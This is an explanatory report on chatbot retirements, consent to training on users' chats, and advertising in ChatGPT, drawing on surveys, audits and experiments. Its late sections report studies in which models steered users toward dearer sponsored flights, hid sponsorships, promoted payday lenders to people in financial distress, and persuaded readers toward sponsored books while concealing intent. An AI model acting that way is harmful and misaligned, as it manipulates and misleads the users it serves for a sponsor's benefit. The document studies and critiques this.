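Longer notice is the easiest remedy. It gives a novelist time to finish her book, and a developer time to follow OpenAI's advice to send the same requests to the old and new models and compare the results before switching. OpenAI could extend its six-month minimum for developers to chat users. But the company set that minimum itself, and it gave developers who use GPT-4o only half that notice. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains of a shutdown "without required notice". A notice period in the contract, with refunds if the company cuts it short, would be harder to ignore.

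Time doesn't help people who have no alternative to switch to. In Wu's collection, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was an adequate substitute. Lai suggests that companies should also offer archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Exporting the user's instructions and the character's remembered history might be enough for someone who thinks of a companion as a set of ideas, but not for someone who thinks it exists only in one model.

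Continued paid access goes further, because people keep the model itself and help pay to run it. OpenAI did this for subscribers in August 2025, and it tells developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. But people who can't pay still lose the model, and some of them may depend on it most. The price can also rise. Digital Matters reports that Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash this winter. And the model may not behave the same if the company keeps changing the routing and filters around it, as GPT-4o's subscribers found in September 2025.

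Preserving a model's weights costs much less than keeping the model available, because it takes disk space but no machines to run the model. Anthropic has committed to keeping its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again one day. Users still lose access in the meantime, but the company could reverse a retirement if the model were needed for research or became cheap enough to offer again.

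If a company releases a model's weights, people can run it on their own or rented computers for as long as they like, and no later update can change it. OpenAI has done this with two models it built for the purpose, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Among the GPT-4o protest posts that made a specific demand, only about 3.5% called for long-term preservation or independent use. Releasing GPT-4o would give competitors a model that was expensive to develop, and the company could never withdraw the released copies or add protections to them for teenagers in distress. The weights alone might not bring back Rui, whose character also depended on ChatGPT's system prompt and what the app remembered about the user.

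## Do people notice a change and choose?

Suppose the homework company emails 1,000 families to announce that it will train a general model on their children's conversations unless they turn off a setting. If 400 families open the email, 200 of those understand it and 40 of those change the setting, the company can truthfully report that it told everyone and that 96% did not object. To interpret that figure, we need to know why the other 960 families did nothing. Similarly, if a company asks parents for permission and they say "yes", we need to know why they agreed.

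### An invented social network

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested how closely people read what they agree to by inviting 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants could join without opening the privacy policy, and 74% did. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service.

In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, an age group more likely to claim to read privacy policies. This time 77.6% skipped the policy.

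| | Time needed to read it | Average time spent by those who opened it | Participants who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, privacy policy | 29–32 minutes | 73 seconds | 97% |
| Students, terms of service | 15–17 minutes | 51 seconds | 93% |
| Over-50s, privacy policy | 26–44 minutes | About 70 seconds | 91.4% |
| Over-50s, terms of service | 16–27 minutes | 81 seconds | 83.4% |

A few careful readers pulled up the students' averages. The median was 14 seconds for each document.

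The researchers had planted absurd clauses in the terms. Under one, NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. Under another, users would pay for the service with their first-born child. Almost all the students (98%) missed these clauses. The terms for the over-50s required users to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ". Accepting that clause doesn't prove that someone missed it. The researchers had described the exercise as a trial before the site's launch and said that participants could delete their accounts afterwards, so a person who spotted the clause could reasonably have assumed that it wouldn't be enforced.

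People seem to read even less outside experiments. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of software companies' customers in 2007, in which fewer than 0.2% of more than 48,000 users opened the terms.

A sign-up experiment can't show how people respond when a product they already use changes. A newcomer to NameDrop has no earlier version to compare with the terms, has stored nothing on the site and wants to join. A parent who has used the homework assistant for a year knows what it used to do. She might also read a notice about one change more carefully, because it is much shorter than a full set of terms. But she trusts the product by now, and her child may be waiting to start an exercise. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that students who felt overloaded by information were less likely to read terms, both at sign-up and when the terms changed, but in the experiment they could observe only the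 sign-up.

### Two changes at WhatsApp

WhatsApp has twice changed its terms for people who were already using it, with very different results. In 2016 it began sharing some user data with its parent company, Facebook. The digital rights group EFF objected that the update screen mentioned only harmless new features such as calling, and that users had to press "Read more" to learn about the data sharing. According to Be Connected's *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021), a guide from an Australian government programme, the change went mostly unnoticed.

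In January 2021 WhatsApp announced another update, which covered messages between users and businesses and what those businesses would share with Facebook. It caused confusion and bad press, and WhatsApp postponed it from February to May. Millions of people installed rival apps such as Signal and Telegram. The 2016 change was arguably more important, because until then, according to EFF, WhatsApp had passed no user information to Facebook. How many people noticed seems to have depended more on publicity than on what the company planned to do with their data.

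Most users who noticed WhatsApp's 2021 update and wanted to switch apps because of it didn't manage to. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* summarises research by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose. About 26% of users wanted to switch because of the update, but only a quarter of those succeeded, and 0.5% of all users uninstalled WhatsApp. Counting only uninstalls would have greatly understated how many users were unhappy with the update.

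The main obstacle to leaving WhatsApp was that people's friends and relatives still used it. Chatbot users don't have to persuade anyone to move with them, so they should find it easier to leave, although they may lose their stored history. Anthropic's 2025 choice screen would be a closer test, because existing users had to answer it. The most useful figures would be how many people left the training switch on and how long they looked at the screen before pressing "Accept".

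### The pull of a default

Researchers at Columbia Business School pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found that preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. If two options would otherwise be equally popular, an effect of 0.68 means that preselecting one instead of the other raises the share of people who choose it from about 37% to about 63%.

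If this average applied to the homework company's setting, about 630 of its 1,000 families would share their conversations with sharing on by default, and about 370 with it off. The families' wishes are the same in both cases, so the default alone would determine whether about 260 of them share, and the company can't treat their inaction as agreement.

The results behind this average vary widely. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, attribute 98% of the variation between the pooled results to real differences between the studies rather than chance, and note that many studies found no effect or a negative one. Another meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, puts the effect of defaults at 0.58, but this estimate is based on only 14 results, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00.

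Both averages may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. After correcting for unpublished failures, it found no remaining evidence that nudges work overall. Defaults are only one kind of nudge, so this doesn't show that defaults have no effect, but it is a good reason to treat 0.68 as an upper estimate. There is also little research on privacy defaults. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a meta-analysis of 54 papers, included only four defaults among its 84 nudges.

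Part of the variation comes from how long people take to decide. Across four experiments and four pilot studies, *The Limits of Defaults* reports a clear advantage for the default when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. This makes pop-ups a poor way to ask for a choice, because they usually appear when someone has opened an app to do something else. A parent who sees the training switch at bedtime, with a worksheet due in the morning, is likely to decide in a couple of seconds.

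Parents may also leave the switch on for different reasons. One may be happy to help improve the model, while others never saw the notice, meant to deal with it later, or assume that the company will do what it likes whatever they choose. The company's records show the same setting for all of them.

### What chatbot users believe about the training setting

The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The invitation did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Only 15 participants (7.1%) had opted out of having their chats used for training. Lack of awareness helps explain this, since only 28.9% knew they could opt out, but most of those who knew had not done so.

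The researchers then showed participants a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out:

| Belief about opting out | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| The company stops using my data for future training, but the model keeps what it has already learned | 54% |
| The company stops using my data, and the model also loses what it learned from it | 36% |
| The company goes on training on my data | 10% |

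The first belief is correct. People who hold the second have no reason to hurry, because they think they can undo everything later. Almost half of the participants made a similar mistake in expecting that deleting their chats or account would remove the learned patterns from the model, either immediately or within a few days.

The opt-out rate may also be low simply because many people had no objection to training, which helps companies' case. When Malki and colleagues asked how concerned people were about it, 73.9% answered "not at all" or "slightly".

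That indifference didn't extend to other uses of the same chats:

| Scenario | Had heard of it before | Chose one of the two highest of five levels of concern |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 75.8% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read chats | 39.8% | 25.2% |
| Advertisers buy insights into a user's health | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| Credit agencies buy predictions about a user's finances | 19.9% | 59.2% |

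People worried most about the uses they had heard of least, which were also the ones that most clearly served someone else's interests. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people can express concern in a survey without having to act on it. Even so, a company that has seen few objections to training shouldn't assume that its users would accept the sale of what it learns about them.

A larger survey found even less awareness. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot every week in mid-2024. Of these, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies didn't. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out.

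Malki and colleagues may have found more people who knew about training because their survey defined it at the start and asked only whether participants had heard of it. Both surveys relied on people who answer questionnaires for money, and both took place before Anthropic introduced its choice screen, so awareness may have grown since. Fewer than a third of participants in each survey knew that they had a choice.

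### What a careful reader would find

Reading everything would take a long time. Chatbot companies' privacy policies are about 54% longer than those for ordinary software, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Companies also put important details in help pages and separate notices.

King and colleagues studied six American developers, collecting 28 documents that were in force in May 2025. They started from each company's main policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what else a user would be shown. They classified the contents by hand because they worried that language models would make errors, and a second team member checked each person's work. They drew their categories mainly from California's privacy law, took others from the GDPR, and added new ones for AI training.

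As well as training by default, they compared how long the companies kept chats and what they did with those of teenagers:

| Company | Ordinary chats | Teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Keeps some or all indefinitely | Probably trains on them |
| Anthropic | Keeps them for 30 days or five years, depending on the training switch | Does not allow users under 18 |
| Google | Keeps them for 18 months by default, or three years after human review | Trains on them only if the teenager opts in |
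| Meta | States no limit | Probably trains on them |
| Microsoft | Does not keep them indefinitely | Does not train on them |
| OpenAI | Keeps some or all indefinitely | Probably trains on them |

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not explain how they treated teenagers' chats, and King and colleagues inferred that these companies made no exception for them in training. The inference is weakest for Amazon, because the researchers state in one place that it accepts users from the age of 13 and in another that it doesn't. Their study also covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. But parents would have had to guess too whether these companies trained on their teenagers' chats.

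The scattered documents also make changes harder to notice. King and colleagues had to read six for OpenAI alone. They found that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not when they add or revise a supporting document. A customer who read every email could still miss a change to the page explaining how the company trains on her chats.

### Better ways of asking

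A short notice on the screen gets more attention than a link. In an experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of the 64 people who saw only a checkbox and a link agreed without opening the policy. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it, enough to read a little over half at a normal speed. This is far better than spending 14 seconds on a document that takes half an hour to read, but people could still miss the sentence that matters. A notice about training should therefore begin by saying that opting out later won't remove what the model has already learned, which over a third of Malki's participants got wrong.

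Length may not be the main difficulty, as Obar (2016) argued in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a submission to Canada's privacy regulator. Most participants saw the documents as an obstacle to what they had come to do, and shorter documents would still be in the way. He suggested learning from the tax system, in which millions of people manage complicated paperwork because they have to and because they can get help. A company could also keep the old terms in force for a month, so that a parent could wait until the homework was done and take longer to decide. That may make her less likely to accept the default.

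If new uses are off by default, people don't have to read anything to avoid them. King and colleagues recommend this default for all training on chats, and say that companies should never include children by default. Malki and colleagues' results suggest that companies would then lose the chats of many people who don't mind. A company can ask those people again later, but if the default is on, the conversations of people who would have refused may already be part of a trained model.

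Bart Custers, a Dutch legal scholar, proposed in 2016 that consent to data use should expire. People usually give it once, when they register, and it lasts indefinitely, although the company's uses for the data and their own preferences may change. Suppose a family lets a company train its AI on their chats in September. With a one-year limit, the company would have to stop the following September unless the family renewed their permission. This would cover gradual changes that the company never considered important enough to announce. Custers offered the idea as a starting point for discussion and recognised that people already receive more consent requests than they can read.

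Medical researchers have developed another approach, called dynamic consent. People who give samples or health records to a research project get an online account where they can learn about new studies and grant or withdraw permission over time. A chatbot company could likewise list each use of a person's chats, with a separate switch for each. But research volunteers have chosen to take part in a project and may be curious about its results. Most chatbot users in the UK surveys had not changed the one training switch they already had, or did not know it existed, so adding more switches would mainly help people who already pay attention.

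Both ideas could worsen consent fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests when there are too many. If each of a person's 30 online accounts asked once a year to renew permission and twice more about other changes, that person would receive 90 requests a year, or nearly two a week. The NameDrop experiment found a link between information overload and unread terms, which suggests that many people would stop reading. The link is only a correlation, though, and doesn't show how many requests are too many.

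The consequences of ignoring a request for permission matter as much as the number of requests. A tired user can close the window and lose nothing if permission lapses and the product keeps working, and the company then has to make a better case next time. If the company instead blocks the product until she answers, she will probably press whichever button gets her back to work.

### What this does to the four views

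The evidence is strongest against the view that it is enough to notify users of a change and let them leave. People miss quiet notices, many misunderstand what opting out does, and in the WhatsApp study most of those who wanted to leave couldn't. The view is still reasonable for changes that few users would mind, and for most people these may include training on their data. It is much less convincing when a company starts selling what it learns about users' health or finances. A company that relies on notice could test it by asking a few hundred users, a week after the notice, what had changed and what they could do about it.

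Asking for new permission works better when users aren't paying attention, because a user who does nothing hasn't agreed. But people who accept terms after 14 seconds will also accept a new purpose if the company interrupts them with a large "Accept" button. Permission is better evidence of agreement when the company asks about the new use separately, preselects neither answer and lets people keep working if they ignore the question.

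These findings strengthen the case for fixed limits, which protect even people who never read notices. But not every limit is necessary, because a setting that is off by default protects the same people and still lets others opt in. A ban needs a further reason, such as pressure on people to agree or harm to people who were never asked. Lawmakers might look for such reasons in the sale of health and financial information, which people are highly concerned about.

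Given the research on defaults, OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day is a poor measure of how many people preferred it. Subscribers had to select the model themselves, and some who would have been content to stay with it had probably moved to the newer one because ChatGPT opened with it. Those who kept selecting GPT-4o had made a more deliberate choice than most users ever make about a chatbot.

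## Does advertising change what a chatbot does for its users?

Since February 2026 OpenAI has shown adverts to people who use ChatGPT for free or on its cheapest paid plan. Whether this changes what the chatbot does for its users depends on how far advertising influences the product. The adverts may only appear beside answers and compete for attention. Sponsors may pay to influence the answers themselves. Or OpenAI may gradually tune the whole product towards conversations that end in a purchase, even if no sponsor pays for a particular answer.

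### From "last resort" to 89 countries

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling". Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, quote both phrases as examples of how AI companies used to talk about advertising. Other companies tried adverts before OpenAI did. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, the search company Perplexity began experimenting with them in 2024, and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later.

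OpenAI announced its own test on 16 January 2026. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, points out that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
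- Adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they carry a clear label.
- Advertisers can't see conversations or buy users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid adverts.
- OpenAI puts users' trust above revenue and does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

Advertising then spread quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Test begins in the United States for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan |
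| 26 March | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 11 August | Launch in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 31 August | Businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa can buy adverts directly; revenue reaches an annual rate of $1 billion |
| 5 October | A visual format with product pictures |
| 21 October | 26 more countries, making 89; over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns |

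OpenAI announced these steps in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

In January OpenAI said it would start with adverts at the bottom of answers. By October it was also testing adverts that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, as Schoon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, so a user may now see an advert before the answer.

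OpenAI had also said that during the test it would keep adverts away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company now accepted some health and finance adverts and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. The marketing software company SE Ranking found adverts on almost 29% of the healthcare prompts it tried, according to *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. The promise covered only the test, and a healthcare prompt might be a question about electric toothbrushes, so these findings don't prove that OpenAI broke it. But someone who had read only the February announcement would have an outdated idea of where adverts can appear.

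### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

When a conversation could include an advert, the system uses a language model to interpret from the exchange so far what the user wants, and then runs an auction, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that each advertiser sets the most it will pay in the auction for views or clicks, and can add "context hints" describing the conversations in which its product may be relevant. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click.

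The guide calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. An advert that fits the conversation can beat one with a higher bid, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. The guide gives no formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply the bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks how to train for a first marathon. A shoe shop bids $3 a click and has a relevance score of 0.9, while a credit card company bids $5 and scores 0.4. The shop wins by 2.7 to 2.0. If the user clicks, the shop pays about $2.22, because that price multiplied by 0.9 matches the card company's 2.0.

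SE Ranking found that about one advert in seven was unrelated to the topic of the prompt. It also found that a few companies dominated some subjects. Booking.com placed 63% of the travel adverts, and the food company Hungryroot placed 80% of those for food and drink.

Advertisers receive total views and clicks, not users' chats. But they can learn a little from a click by putting a tracking code in the advert's link. If the shoe shop runs a separate advert for beginners, it can guess that a visitor who arrives through that link has been asking about a first race. The guess is rough because context hints don't restrict an advert to matching conversations.

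### Past chats in the United States and Europe

OpenAI announced in January that it would choose adverts to suit the user's current conversation. When the American test began in February, the company was also using past chats and past interactions with adverts. A woman who mentioned her pregnancy in one conversation could therefore see an advert for pushchairs weeks later, while asking for a recipe. She can turn personalisation off. According to the guide for advertisers, the use of wider ChatGPT activity depends on that setting. The guide doesn't describe a separate rule for Europe.

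Companies have less freedom in Europe to use past chats for advertising without users' consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on its legitimate interest to personalise adverts on Facebook for users who had not consented. A court would probably apply similar reasoning to a chatbot that uses old conversations to target adverts. An advert based only on the current question is easier to defend, because it doesn't require a profile of the user. American law has no equivalent general rule, so users there depend mainly on OpenAI's promises and settings.

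In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might later see adverts for hiking boots. The change took effect on 16 December, but Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics this way, but people could opt out only by not using the assistant.

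Meta already used people's likes and posts to personalise adverts, and it notified users before it began using their chats with Meta AI as well, so it could present the change as a small extension. But people tell an assistant things they would never post. Users also can't see the change in the chat, because Meta AI can give the same advice about hiking as before while the advert appears in another app.

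### OpenAI's case and Anthropic's

OpenAI mainly argues that adverts pay for free access. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). Users who dislike adverts can pay for the Plus plan, or use the Free plan without adverts and get fewer messages a day.

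In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the adverts. It gave no figures, and the test was only six weeks old. Steady trust is also poor evidence that answers are independent, because people who don't notice bias have no reason to lose trust. SE Ranking found more direct evidence. In 96% of the cases where an advert appeared, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This fits OpenAI's account, but the study would be more informative if it compared how often ChatGPT cited the same companies before they began to advertise.

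Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, which *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* calls its "Space to Think" philosophy. It said that Claude would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers. For example, it said that when a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without adverts can explore stress, habits and surroundings, but one that depends on adverts has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even adverts clearly separated from answers would give a company an incentive to make people use the product more, which isn't always good for them.

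Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so it can forgo advertising more easily than OpenAI, which has over a billion mostly non-paying users. The pledge is also good marketing. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes that both companies ran Super Bowl commercials and that Anthropic's were better received. The pledge is not permanent. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider, and in 2025 it had already moved away from its earlier position on training with users' chats.

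### What 91 invented accounts saw

In August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they describe as the first empirical study of adverts in a chatbot's public interface. They used a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run invented user accounts and record what each is shown. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. With 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers.

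There was about one advert for every 35 conversations. SE Ranking found a much higher rate, about one in four, but it asked commercial questions. Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for roughly 57% of the adverts in the audit. Most adverts promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all appeared "clearly separated" from the chatbot's answer.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get adverts. For each additional $1,000 of median household income in the neighbourhood, the odds of seeing one fell by about 2%. At that rate, if an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 saw adverts in 4% of its conversations, an otherwise similar account from a $100,000 neighbourhood would see adverts in about 1.5%. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

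The audit can't show what caused the difference. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, the system may have assigned the accounts different commercial values, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. Any of these could have happened without OpenAI deciding to target people with less money.

A sock-puppet audit is useful because researchers know exactly what each account has typed, which they can't know about real users. But invented users don't return to a shop they liked or ask about a sick parent, so their adverts may differ from those that real people see. This audit also measured only the adverts, not the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether sponsors influenced the answers.

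### What an operator can make a model do

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company asks a model to favour sponsors. They set up an imaginary flight-booking assistant whose system prompt encouraged the model to prioritise certain airlines but didn't order it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so an airline's reputation couldn't explain the results.

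Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. The differences between models were large:

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers in these replies, but the replies could still serve the sponsor by omitting information. On average, the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned an alternative, and left out the price in 21%.

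Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when told to act only in the customer's interest. The same instruction usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend it more often, so even an operator with good intentions would need to test its prompt.

The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions in these experiments themselves, so the results show what operators could make models do but aren't evidence that OpenAI sells ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that adverts don't influence what ChatGPT tells people.

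*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It also tested the effect of adding a short request to the user's message. One request asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero on the two from OpenAI. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser reduced the rate only to 20% on the downloadable models.

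The result for the table is less surprising than it looks, because the request also told the model to choose by price. The request worked because the model could see both flights. A company could stop this from working by leaving cheaper flights out of the list, and users have to suspect a problem before they think to make the request.

The replication also shows how hard these measurements are to compare over time. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in the original study. Maier and colleagues think OpenAI had probably changed the model it offered under that name. Scoring may also matter, because the share of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies from the downloadable models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three models scored them.

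In the most worrying test, the user was in financial distress and the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against borrowing from these lenders. The researchers estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the rate by less than two percentage points, but 30 replies are too few for such a precise estimate.

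### Whether people notice and accept promotion

Salvi and colleagues tested promotion on 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so without promotion, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
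|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded users to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same persuasion, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded users while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score is the average, across participants, of the share of books they named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Persuasion strongly affected what people chose, while position made little difference. The labels barely protected people, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough that it could be due to chance.

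OpenAI's published design separates adverts from the text of the answer, so it is closer to the conditions that changed only a book's position. The results suggest that this separation protects users better than a label would if the chatbot itself were selling. They also suggest how much an advertiser might gain if OpenAI ended the separation.

The participants did not seem to regret their choices much. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the sponsored books were a random selection from the catalogue, so they were probably as good as the rest, and choosing one did less harm than paying twice as much for a flight would.

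An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), placed personalised adverts inside a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites it as finding that many readers failed to recognise a sponsored recommendation even when the chatbot disclosed it. Adding the adverts lowered the models' scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so a chatbot can start promoting products without becoming noticeably worse at its other work.

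People are more willing to accept adverts they can recognise. Forrester found that most members of its consumer panel would put up with adverts in return for free access, but disliked promotion that was hard to tell apart from helpful information. Visible adverts also have drawbacks, and *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (2025) lists annoyance, extra mental effort and poorer recall of what people have read.

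### Evidence about adverts beside answers

Outsiders can study separate adverts fairly easily, because anyone can record them. Repeated audits could show whether adverts become more frequent, move closer to the answer or appear more often to particular groups. To find out whether adverts make ChatGPT less useful, researchers would need to show them to a random half of willing users and compare how well the two halves complete the same tasks. OpenAI could do this at a much larger scale and publish the results, including the trust figures it has so far only described.

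### Evidence about altered answers

It is hard to prove that advertising has changed a chatbot's answers. Schneier on Security describes rampant speculation among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. But a recommendation of an advertiser doesn't prove this, since Booking.com, for example, would appear in many answers about hotels even if advertising had no influence on them.

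Comparing a free account with an ad-free one isn't enough to show that advertising changed the answers, because GPT-6's style already differs between Free and Plus accounts. Models may also adapt to what they know about a user. In a study of 13 models by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights averaging $198 more for wealthy profiles than for low-income ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). A high price alone therefore doesn't show that an airline paid for the recommendation.

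A better test would involve a company that advertises on ChatGPT. Suppose a hotel chain tosses a coin each week for 20 weeks to decide whether to run its campaign, and researchers ask ChatGPT the same 500 questions about hotels every week. If ChatGPT recommends the chain in 12% of answers whether or not the campaign is running, buying adverts probably isn't affecting its recommendations much. If the share rises to 18% in weeks with adverts, something connected with the campaign is influencing the answers. The coin toss matters because it makes a model update equally likely to fall in either kind of week.

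*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check for subtle favouritism without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. That is true of a single user reading a single answer, but the hotel test could reveal favouritism without that access. The test couldn't show whether the favouritism came from the system prompt, the training or the search results that ChatGPT reads, and it would miss a bias that favours a whole industry regardless of which companies are currently advertising.

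### Evidence about a gradual commercial turn

A company can make its chatbot more commercial by keeping whichever versions earn the most, as with the homework assistant's bookings, even if it never tells the chatbot to favour a sponsor. After a year of this, someone who mentions sleeping badly may get more advice about mattresses and less about stress.

*Advertising Will Change AI*, a post on the website of the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second group of customers, with more money than users, and that developers start to serve their needs. Ordinary product tests may not reveal the shift. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, points out that a company's usual test records whether a traveller booked, so the result is the same whether the chatbot found a better trip or steered the traveller towards a worse one with a higher commission.

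The pressure to move in this direction could grow if adverts disappoint the businesses that buy them. In *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, Rijo (2026) calculates that a click on a ChatGPT advert would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's. One advertiser whose figures are known paid $1.72. This is a single account, but if the gap is typical, OpenAI would have to lower its prices or make clicks more valuable to advertisers. Its promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT doesn't rule out optimising for clicks or purchases.

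Advertising could also affect people who pay to avoid it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that sells several plans, some with adverts and some without. The company offers lower quality on the middle plans, which carry some advertising. This makes them a less attractive alternative to the ad-free plan, so the company can charge more for that plan without improving it. Some users of the plan with the most adverts gain, while the others lose. ChatGPT Go, which has both a fee and adverts, resembles such a middle plan, but the model is a prediction about incentives, not evidence of what OpenAI has done.

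Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* claims that OpenAI was secretly preparing ChatGPT for adverts before announcing them. The marketing agency reports that from 1 December 2025 ChatGPT's average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4, and that more of the queries the agency tracked fell into commercially valuable categories. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI might equally have added citations to make answers easier to check.

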